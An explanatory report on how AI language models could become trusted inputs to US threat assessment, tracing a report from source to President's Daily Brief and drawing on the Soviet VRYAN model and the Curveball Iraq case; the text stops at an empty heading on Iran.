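# How AI systems could become trusted inputs to national-security threat assessment

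## How a judgement about an adversary is made and reaches a leader

A threat assessment is a judgement of what an adversary can do, what it intends and how likely it is to act. Governments use these judgements when deciding whether to put forces on alert, open talks or strike first. In the United States, 18 intelligence agencies contribute to them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits foreign sources and writes much of the analysis that presidents receive, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies' work. Leaders mostly see finished intelligence, which has been analyzed and reviewed for decision-makers, rather than raw reports from sources.

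Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to requests. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a think-tank study of the American and Australian intelligence agencies, found that managers had banned generative AI or severely limited its use. By 2026 the CIA said that AI had produced an intelligence report on its own, and *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that the NSA was about to set up a center devoted to the technology. The easiest way to see where a language model could change a leader's view is to follow a single report from its source to the leader's desk. Nearly all public accounts of that path are American, and other governments may work differently.

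### From the source to the analyst

In an invented case, a railway clerk in a hostile state passes a note to the CIA officer who recruited him, reporting that two trains carrying about sixty armored vehicles have reached a town near a neighbor's border. A colleague told the clerk why the troops had come, using a word that can mean either "exercise" or "operation". The railway has also booked the same flatcars for a return journey in twelve days. This is the least striking detail in the note, but it is the only hint that the troops plan to go home.

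The clerk is the first person who can change the report's meaning. He saw the trains but only heard about their purpose, and if the officer's write-up drops that difference, readers in Washington will mistake hearsay for observation. The clerk may also have invented the whole account to keep his pay. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, expects more such fabrication because an agent can give a language model names, organizational structures and his own past reports, and get back plausible stories. His article is a warning and makes few claims about what agents are doing now. He recommends the old remedy of testing each source's reliability over time and checking human and technical reporting against each other.

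The next step is translation. A careful translator gives both readings of an ambiguous word, but software that produces one smooth English sentence hides the ambiguity from a reader who has only the English. Machines already do much of this work on intercepted communications. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, a 2026 opinion article, describes an NSA program that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort millions of intercepts and read only the relevant fraction.

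Triage, the sorting of reports by priority, can change a judgement without changing a word of any report. If a ranking system puts armored vehicles at the top of the queue and freight bookings at the bottom, the analyst reads that sixty vehicles are going to the border but not that their return transport is already booked. Whoever chose the ranking rules has influenced the assessment, probably without knowing that the bookings existed.

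### Capability and intention

The analyst who receives the note has to judge the adversary's capability and its intention. Capability is what the adversary can do with sixty vehicles, their crews, their fuel and the roads available. Intention is what its leaders mean to do. A satellite can photograph the vehicles, which counts as independent confirmation because the photograph does not come from the clerk or share his errors, but it cannot photograph a decision. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, says that the United States takes satellite pictures of missile placements but needs recruited sources with access to another country's deliberations to learn about them.

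Few sources know what an adversary's leaders intend, and the fewer there are, the harder it is to check one against another. The leaders may not have decided yet, or they may change their minds the day after the report. They have reason to hide a planned attack and sometimes to feign one. Decoys can mislead a satellite too, but another sensor may expose them. Intentions are harder to check because the visible facts often fit several explanations equally well. Sixty vehicles near a border could mean an exercise, a threat meant to extract concessions, or the start of an invasion. The analyst has to infer which one is right, and a well-written but wrong argument can do the most damage at that step.

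### The analytic standards

Written rules govern this inference at US agencies. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces them to a law Congress passed in 2004, after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards.

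The product should first identify the sources its judgements rest on and describe whatever affects their quality, such as a source's access, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. An honest description of the railway clerk would make clear that he has direct access to train movements but only second-hand knowledge of their purpose.

The analyst must also distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. The trains' arrival is information, but the idea that the flatcar booking reflects the army's real plans is an assumption. If the judgement depends on that assumption, the analyst should state it in the product and explain what follows if it proves false.

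For likelihood, the directive prescribes one of two sets of words, each tied to a range of probability:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
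| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Terms such as "unlikely" cover wide ranges of probability. A leader who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may not realize that the word can include a 40 percent chance.

Analysts state how likely an event is separately from their confidence in that judgement, which depends on how solid its basis is. The directive forbids putting the two in the same sentence, so a compliant draft might read: "An attack this month is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests largely on one source's account of railway bookings." If an editor deletes the second sentence, the estimate stays the same but the reader loses the reason to doubt it.

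Analysis of alternatives means setting out other plausible explanations and the signs that would favor them. Here the analyst might write that field hospitals near the town, or a cancelled return booking, would suggest that an attack is more likely. When agencies disagree significantly, the directive requires that readers be told.

These rules govern the text, and a text that follows them can still be wrong. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article that defends the standards, warns that tradecraft can become a performance for the bureaucracy. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes a harsher complaint that the finished document mostly omits the rejected hypotheses and the doubts about sources. Its writers build AI-based analysis programs, so they have an interest in finding the old product inadequate, but the one-page format described below gives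 their complaint some force.

### Review, coordination and the briefing

The draft goes to the analyst's managers and editors. Root, a CIA analyst for 15 years, explains in *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief* that articles for the president often run to a single page, open with the main conclusion and go through many rounds of review. After that, they count as the intelligence community's analysis and no longer as the analyst's own. Reviewers can catch a mistake in any round, but they can also cut the detail about the flatcars to meet the word limit.

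Then other agencies comment. Military analysts might accept the count of vehicles but read the movement as preparation for war. They can press for different wording or have a dissent recorded. Beth Sanner ran the President's Daily Brief for two years and then briefed Donald Trump in his first term. In The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, she said she wanted regional experts to check whether a dissent was valid and whether the editing had been right. In her experience, most readers valued dissents even when they disagreed with them.

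This coordination depends on agencies being willing to work together. A Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried in The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, reported that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that consolidates the agencies' views. Two former officials and a current one also said that some analysts avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the process, and an ODNI official said that the council's output was close to its historic level. In another version of the story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official said that the CIA had recently resumed co-authoring some assessments. If the officials are right about the earlier break, fewer rival experts were reading each draft, and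 errors by people or machines were more likely to be missed.

The last stage is the President's Daily Brief, a summary for the president and senior advisers. ODNI says the director of national intelligence selects its contents. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says officials compete over which articles go in, how long they run and where they appear. On the morning of delivery, the writers brief the briefers, who then brief the principals. Someone could still tilt the result at this point without changing the text. Sanner told The Cipher Brief that a director could tell the briefer to leave an item out, or could announce after the briefing that the analysis was poor.

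The clerk's report could survive every earlier step intact and still change nobody's mind, because leaders don't always read or listen to what they are given. Sanner recalled that President Clinton read the document but took almost no briefings, while Trump in his first term did not read it and took oral briefings two or three times a week. In a 1970 memorandum for Henry Kissinger, quoted in FAS's *An Intimate Look at the President’s Daily Brief (1970)*, Andrew Marshall recorded a widespread suspicion that the president never read the CIA's brief.

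### What a language model does at these steps

Developers train a language model by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing. Further training favors replies that people or automated graders rate highly. When the model answers a request, it computes which fragments are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Unless developers add a separate check, no step in this process checks the answer against facts about the world.

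That is why a model can state falsehoods fluently. Its training text contains many examples of the style of official assessments but perhaps nothing about a particular border town, so the model can get the style right and invent the facts. Further training can make this worse if graders reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. Human writers who don't know their subject often reveal it through vague or clumsy phrasing, but a model's invented sentences may read exactly like its accurate ones, including the prescribed probability words.

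When a model searches, it can find documents that match the meaning of a question even when they use different words, but its answer doesn't show which documents it missed. When it summarizes, it can leave out the flatcars, and it can also add something that was not in the source. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report in which a suspected spy drives through stop lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says he drove "evasively" adds a motive that the watchers did not report. A summary of the clerk's note that had the armor "massing" at the border would do the same. When a model drafts, it turns notes into an argument and so helps choose what the argument is about. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Pfaff, a professor at the National Intelligence University, argues that this early framing matters more than any single conclusion. She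 fears that analysts will give too much weight to hypotheses that are "convincing-but-wrong", though she offers no measurements.

Agencies can also have a model answer from retrieved documents. The system searches an archive, places the passages it finds in the model's input, and asks for an answer with citations. This gives the analyst something to check and tends to reduce invention, but does not eliminate it. The search may miss the decisive document, or the model may merge two passages about different units or attach a citation that does not support the sentence. If five later reports all draw on the clerk's note, an answer citing all five looks well confirmed even though it depends on one man. An analyst can discover this only from each report's provenance, the record of where its claims came from and what was done to them on the way.

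McMahon worked out what a tool would have to do to meet just two of the nine standards, those on separating information from judgement and on analysing alternatives. It would need to link to the original documents, mark exact quotations, label its own characterizations, and revise its assumptions when new evidence undercuts them. The analyst cannot rely on the model's explanation of its reasoning and has to rebuild the argument from the documents because, as the practitioners in The Cipher Brief point out, that explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its conclusion. McMahon also observed that Directive 203 does not explicitly address technology, and he wants it amended so that a human analyst remains accountable for the product.

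Time pressure works against that kind of checking. The Cipher Brief notes that a machine may return correlations in seconds while coordination and approval still take hours or days, which makes the human steps look like the bottleneck. Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make restraint harder to sustain. The Cipher Brief article also claims that senior policymakers already receive some AI-generated products with minimal human involvement, though it does not name the products. It describes a future in which an ambassador asks a system for an updated threat picture half an hour before a meeting. The ambassador would see dissenting views only if the system were designed to show them.

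### Four meanings of "trusted"

Officials and companies often speak of a "trusted" AI system, and the word can mean four different things.

Officials may approve a system for a government network, usually by recording the approval in an authority to operate. Approval covers where the system may run and what data it may use, but does not establish that its judgement of a foreign army is sound. An agency may have bought the system, which shows that somebody expected it to be useful. Analysts may rely on it, meaning that they act on its output without checking it independently. Heavy use does not prove reliance, since an analyst who asks a model a hundred questions and verifies every answer relies on it very little. A leader may believe an assessment that the system helped to produce, possibly without knowing that a machine was involved.

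None of these guarantees the next, and belief can arise without purchase or approval by the leader's own government, for example when an ally's assessment contains a model's error. The public cases provide evidence on each meaning. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for language models, mainly concerns approval, while the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic concerns purchase and its terms. The use of the Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran concerns reliance, as do experiments on machine advice. Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2025 show what leaders believed and what they set aside when the assessments came from people. The oldest case, a Soviet computer model of the 1980s that scored the danger of an American attack, concerns both reliance and belief.

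## The Soviet computer model that scored the danger of an American attack

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, told the country's leaders in the Politburo that it could no longer compare Soviet and American strength without a computer model. The Politburo approved the idea, and in 1979 the KGB began running a program that reduced the balance between the superpowers to a single number. Its main purpose was to warn when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first.

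Most public knowledge of the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published the review after a 12-year fight for its release, with many of the sources blacked out. The figures below are therefore American intelligence about a Soviet program, and the board qualified many of them with "reportedly".

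### How the model produced its score

Military and economic specialists built the model around a database of 40,000 weighted elements. According to the Advisory Board, they chose the military, political and economic factors they believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

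| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

KGB officials had at first hoped that technical progress would raise the score. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to one sentence in the review, with its source blacked out, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

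The board never saw the individual elements or their weights, though the score depended a good deal on both. In an invented model with only two elements, the Soviet Union might stand at 90 percent of the American level in steel output and 20 percent in computing. With equal weights the score is 55, just short of safe. If steel counts three times as much as computing, the score rises to a comfortable 72.5. If computing counts three times as much as steel, it falls to 37.5, which is an emergency. The underlying figures are the same in all three cases, but a leader who sees only the final score can't tell that somebody's choice of weights produced it.

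Even with perfect weights, the score would have measured only capability. The KGB turned it into a warning about intentions by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The program did not test this assumption, so every fall in relative Soviet strength counted as a rise in the danger of attack, regardless of what American leaders intended.

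Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was among the Soviet officials most pessimistic about the United States. In a September 1983 article, he accused Washington of preparing a disarming nuclear strike. But he also argued that the defender would always keep enough weapons to do the attacker unacceptable damage, so only "suicides" would gamble on striking first. This was an obvious objection to the model, since it implied that a country with a score of 45 could still deter one with a score of 100.

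### What Moscow asked its officers to find

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made the search for evidence the service's top priority. The effort became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often call both the operation and the computer model VRYAN. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, reported from East German secret-police files that the KGB received funding for 300 new positions for the operation.

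Andropov's planners asked for more time but had to finish the first instructions by November 1981, and some officers abroad thought the questions were badly designed because of the rush. According to the Advisory Board, Moscow asked for NATO's war plans and for details of the airborne headquarters from which an American president could direct a war. It also asked about flows of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of expensive jewelry and rare paintings. Officers in London had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and report blood drives.

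A blood drive is evidence of a coming attack only if blood drives are more common before attacks than in ordinary months. A government expecting a nuclear war might well collect blood and food, but no country had ever prepared the kind of attack Moscow feared, so the KGB had no record from which to work out how strongly any of these signs indicated an attack.

From February 1983 the KGB's stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. A long run of empty reports could have been useful evidence that no attack was coming, but Moscow's responses encouraged officers to find something to report. In March 1984 headquarters praised the London station's story about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. That month the head of the station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. Officers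 took the story from a British newspaper but sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent cable after listening to a BBC report.

None of the London officers who did most of this work believed an American attack was near. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station's own alarming reports might be partly to blame. But the officers kept sending what Moscow had asked for. The board concluded that the leaders' anxiety was producing more RYAN reports, which made the leaders more anxious.

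### Many reports and no independent check

KGB reports from abroad usually omitted their specific sources. A reader in Moscow might not know that a cable about cruise missiles came from a newspaper, and could not tell that its author doubted the threat. Without sources, it was also harder to notice when several reports came from the same published story.

Moscow told allied intelligence services what signs to look for. Andropov personally pressed the Czechoslovak interior minister to join the effort, and Prague then ordered its officers abroad to collect the same kinds of signs as the KGB. The head of the KGB's RYAN program later called Czechoslovak reporting on the US Federal Emergency Management Agency "priceless". Agreement between the two services could look like confirmation, but it was weak evidence of preparations for war because both had searched for the same things.

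Other potential critics had little chance to disagree. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent Soviet ambassadors an unprecedented cable telling them not to obstruct intelligence officers. Civilian specialists on American affairs had mostly considered US policy hostile but had not expected it to lead to nuclear war. By early 1983 they too sounded more pessimistic, and the Advisory Board thought they had probably realized how far their views differed from those of officials. Many senior experts inside the KGB had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but they generally accepted that the United States might attack if it became much stronger. The model depended on that premise, so even these critics were unlikely to challenge the model.

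The board's account describes no testing of the model by anyone outside the program. Such testing would have been difficult because there were no past surprise nuclear attacks to compare the model's predictions with. But somebody could have checked individual inputs, or asked whether a high American score had ever led to an attack. The Soviet assessment of the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany in late 1983, shows why checking inputs mattered. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometers, enough to reach Moscow, but its actual range was 1,800 kilometers, which was too short. The wrong figure raised Soviet fears of an attack with only minutes of warning, though the public record doesn't show whether it was entered into the model.

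The officers' reports also had an uncertain effect on the score. The board wrote that trivial items from public sources found their way into "the data base", but did not say how much they changed the result. A story about blood donors could hardly have counted for much beside figures for the whole Soviet economy. The reports may have had more effect on the people who read the score, who had already received many cables about preparations for war by the time the next monthly figure arrived.

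### Who saw the score

The Politburo reportedly received assessments based on the model once a month, although only a few of its members took part in discussions of security. The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A supposedly scientific program that expressed a confusing balance of power in numbers might have seemed more credible to them than a written argument. This is a reasonable guess, but the board did not support it with testimony from anyone who had read the assessments.

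American analysts writing in 1988 thought the model's results might have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. They also judged that Operation RYAN began because political leaders were concerned, and that it was not solely the intelligence services' idea. The leaders' fear could therefore have come before the model's score, which gave it a more precise form. *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations, Undated (circa 1996)* (Greenewald, 2020) includes a declassified paragraph about a 1981 KGB estimate that broke sharply with those of the 1970s. Such a change would be consistent with a falling score but does not show that the model caused it.

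The board conceded that it was not clear how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. Even a small influence was dangerous because Soviet military doctrine held that the side launching massed nuclear strikes first would gain an overwhelming advantage. A leader who accepted both the doctrine and the score had a reason to attack before the score fell any further. In the terms this report uses for later cases, the model had access to the country's most powerful leaders, but nobody has shown how much they relied on it.

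### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO headquarters staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the fictional scenario, in which fighting between Soviet and American clients in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell to a Soviet offensive. The 1983 exercise used new release procedures. It also simulated moving NATO's forces from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier versions had kept them on general alert throughout.

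Moscow cabled its intelligence stations in Western Europe on November 8 or 9 to look for signs of an attack. The Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert and that helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions from November 4 to 10, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat. The exercise ended, and the alert was over by November 11. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried but admitted that it was hard to gauge how worried they were.

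Its account of these days contains no evidence that anyone consulted the computer model. The only score it gives is the 45 reached by 1984, so the score Soviet leaders would have seen in November 1983 is unknown.

American commanders did not grasp the scale of the Soviet reaction until the exercise was over. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, knew that some Soviet units had raised their alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board considered his decision fortunate but poorly informed. No President's Daily Brief of the period mentioned the exercise.

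### The case that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack

The historian Simon Miles makes the leading case that the war scare did not happen in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He argues that Operation RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact's observers watched Able Archer calmly. If he is right, RYAN could not have frightened the leaders into considering war, and the people best placed to notice a danger saw none.

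East German files give his first point some support. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) describes talks in August 1984 at which the KGB presented a new system for detecting preparations for a first strike. Markus Wolf, a deputy minister of the Stasi, the East German secret police, wrote it nine months after Able Archer. A KGB catalog of warning signs in the Wilson Center Digital Archive is dated November 1984. These dates also call for caution about the board's claim that a working computer model existed from 1979, unless the model was well ahead of the rest of the program.

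American analysts at the time had other reasons for doubt. In December 1983, the CIA judged in an analysis published by the National Security Archive that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Soviet leaders had much to gain from sounding frightened because they wanted to stop the new American missiles in Europe, weaken Reagan before the 1984 election and demand more discipline at home. US intelligence agencies added in a formal estimate in May 1984 that the Soviet Union had not put its forces as a whole on a war footing. The analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders would not have confined the alert to selected air units if they had expected a nuclear attack. The pause in flying also overlapped with a Soviet national holiday.

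The first reply to the claim that the war scare was propaganda is that Andropov gave his warnings to KGB officers behind closed doors rather than to the public. The National Security Archive has published the texts of his 1981 speeches. For years, evidence from the Soviet side had come largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected to Britain in 1985. The Archive argues that the new documents support his account, and says that worries about war in the fall of 1983 reached the Politburo and the General Staff. Business Insider's *A Declassified CIA Paper Shows How Close The US And The Soviets* describes a paper in which Ben Fischer, then a CIA historian, concluded that RYAN was "for real".

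In response to the argument that the alert was limited, the Advisory Board pointed out that Soviet commanders had ordered many of their measures in secret. They might have wanted to be ready enough to survive an attack without provoking one. American analysts had also assumed that units they had no information about were at normal readiness, so the alert might have been wider than it looked. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, told Reagan in June 1984 that some Soviet measures were too costly to be just bluster. For example, the army had stopped lending trucks and soldiers for the harvest, and factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks.

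These replies show that the concern was more than a public performance. They are much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack during Able Archer, a question that Miles's evidence about the observers directly addresses. The warning system was only half-built, which weakens any claim that its output caused the leaders' fear. It doesn't show that they weren't afraid, since fear was the reason for building the system. The board called the account in its review a plausible interpretation and said it was not meant as the final word, but the National Security Archive presented the review as proof that the war scare was real.

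The board was more certain about the failure in Washington. Two estimates in 1984 stated flatly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, although the analysts admitted that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions. The board wanted analysts to give each major explanation two separate weights, one for how likely it was and another for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. An explanation with only a one-in-five chance of being right might still deserve the most attention if ignoring it could lead to a nuclear war. Soviet leaders could not have learned either weight from their model's single score out of 100.

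### How the fear faded

By the middle of 1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed the demands for RYAN reports had become a ritual. In November the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to return to arms talks. When an officer visiting from London in January 1985 tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend at headquarters, the friend dismissed it with what the Advisory Board called "a strong Russian expletive". The board thought the main reason for the change was probably that the attack had never come. The collection effort had also presumably failed to find concrete preparations for one, and Ogarkov had lost his post.

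By then the model's reported score was only five points above its critical threshold. If the Politburo had relied heavily on the score, its members should have been growing more alarmed, but they were preparing to negotiate. This is the best available evidence that the score did not determine their view of the United States. It is not proof, because the monthly figures are not public and the score may have recovered during the year.

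## Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2025: intelligence that moved leaders and intelligence that did not

Two American cases show more than the Soviet files do about how an assessment reaches a leader, though neither assessment used a computer model. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and four months later Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence for that claim to the United Nations Security Council. In March 2025 the agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and in June President Trump said publicly that they were wrong.

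The judgement about Iraq's biological weapons was false, and it rested largely on one man. After the invasion, President Bush asked the Silberman-Robb Commission to find out how the agencies had made this mistake. Its 2005 report includes a *Case Study* of Iraq, which draws on the agencies' own documents and on interviews with hundreds of current and former officials. The commission did not name the foreign service that handled the man, but *The Curveball Saga*, a Los Angeles Times investigation (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), identified it as Germany's Federal Intelligence Service, the BND.

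### From German debriefings to Washington

Curveball was the American codename for an Iraqi chemical engineer who came to the agencies' attention in early 2000. He said Iraq had built several mobile units for making biological weapons and one had started production as early as 1997. BND officers questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources. By September 2001 the Service had sent almost 100 of his reports to the rest of the US intelligence community.

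The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to talk to them and spoke no English. A Pentagon employee on loan to the CIA did meet him once, in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed several coworkers, and the employee was trying to find out whether he had been near a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. CIA weapons analysts heard about this informally. The employee's concerns reached supervisors by email on February 4, 2003, the day before Powell's speech.

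American readers of the reports therefore had almost no way to judge the man himself, and nobody checked his background. Defense HUMINT officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit". They considered a source validated if analysts found his information believable. But analysts could check only whether the story was consistent, technically plausible and in line with earlier intelligence, and they decided that it was. A competent engineer could have passed those checks with an invented story, even if he had never worked where he said he had.

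### From his reports to the October 2002 estimate

More warnings followed. In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. CIA officers shared this with the agency's own weapons analysts but not with analysts elsewhere. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

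Satellite images also contradicted him. They showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile units used at one site. The analysts set this aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool American intelligence. Meanwhile, official claims about Iraq's weapons became steadily firmer:

| Date | Source of the claim | What it told readers or listeners |
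|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | A single credible source suggests that Iraq has produced biological agents, but the agencies cannot confirm it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| Late September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | High confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

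A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative written judgement on a subject. The 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the mobile units to multiple sources, so readers could not tell how heavily it relied on one of them. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the units, while three other people had supplied one each.

One of the three was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought to the Pentagon's attention. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognize which report it concerned. By July they were using his information again, and it went into the October estimate. A language model searching the same archive would have found the report without the warning.

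The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". According to the commission, the word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. The description did not mention that the agencies lacked direct access to him or that the BND found him hard to handle.

The commission called one cause of this false certainty "layering", building a judgement on an earlier one without carrying over the earlier doubts. Each new paper could cite the last as established, even when the evidence had barely changed.

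### From the estimate to Powell's speech

In the fall of 2002 the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that the BND would deny all this in public. The division chief said he passed the warning to three CIA offices but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

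At a heated CIA meeting on December 19, an officer from his division argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time, and that it had declined once he had secured the right to stay in Germany. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to certain places, and that he could have learned some of the rest from published material. A CIA weapons analyst answered that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them.

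An aide to CIA deputy director John McLaughlin had called the meeting, and he thought the analyst knew the case best. The aide's written summary began with five reasons for believing Curveball. It then mentioned "legitimate questions" about the source's truthfulness and noted that the BND might be lowering its opinion of him. It left out the breakdown and the German's suspicion that Curveball had made the story up.

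On January 27, 2003, the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very carefully before using it. The division chief said he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and mentioned problems with the German reporting to Tenet the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such conversation, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission could not fully reconcile these accounts, but it concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when people wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. It found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts, although he and his staff spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech.

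Powell described the mobile units to the Security Council on February 5. The National Security Archive recounts that he also held up a vial of powder and said the same amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands. His speech also used information from the Iraqi National Congress defector. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended two meetings to check the draft, but he did not realize the information came from the defector. BND officials told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans that Curveball's claims were "not proven".

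After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no mobile biological program. Travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the fatal accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports two months later. It suspected that he had lied to gain permanent asylum.

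### Whose minds Curveball changed

Curveball had the clearest effect on the analysts. Earlier estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons, and his reports were the main reason the agencies decided in 2002 that it had them. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* pointed out that he also influenced their view of chemical weapons, about which he claimed no inside knowledge. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the conclusion that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country making and hiding biological weapons was probably doing the same with chemical ones. A reader of the estimate would have seen two alarming judgements and might not have known that confidence in the biological one had raised confidence in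 the chemical one.

There is much less evidence that he changed the minds of political leaders. The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, before the agencies had written a classified estimate. The Senate requested that estimate in September, and analysts told the commission that the prospect of war had already pushed them towards worst-case thinking. This sequence suggests that leaders used the claim mainly to support a view they already held. They also had other grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, concealed much of its nuclear program until 1991 and obstructed UN inspectors for years.

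Without Curveball, the biological weapons case would have been very thin. McLaughlin's aide told the commission that the case would have had one other human source and "not much more". The agencies would still have made their nuclear claim, which relied mostly on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, so leaders might well still have believed that Iraq was dangerous. But Curveball gave them a detailed story that Powell could present in public.

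He may also have made them more certain over time. The commission found that articles it read from the President's Daily Brief attributed claims to several sources when the information rested heavily on one. Their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text, and daily repetition made the claims seem better confirmed. The commission was studying the agencies' errors, and its account does not show how much this repetition affected the president.

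The commission found no evidence that leaders pressed the analysts to support a decision to go to war, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing a judgement because of such pressure. But the analysts already assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and the commission concluded that they had come to demand proof that he was not.

### The assessment of Iran that Trump rejected

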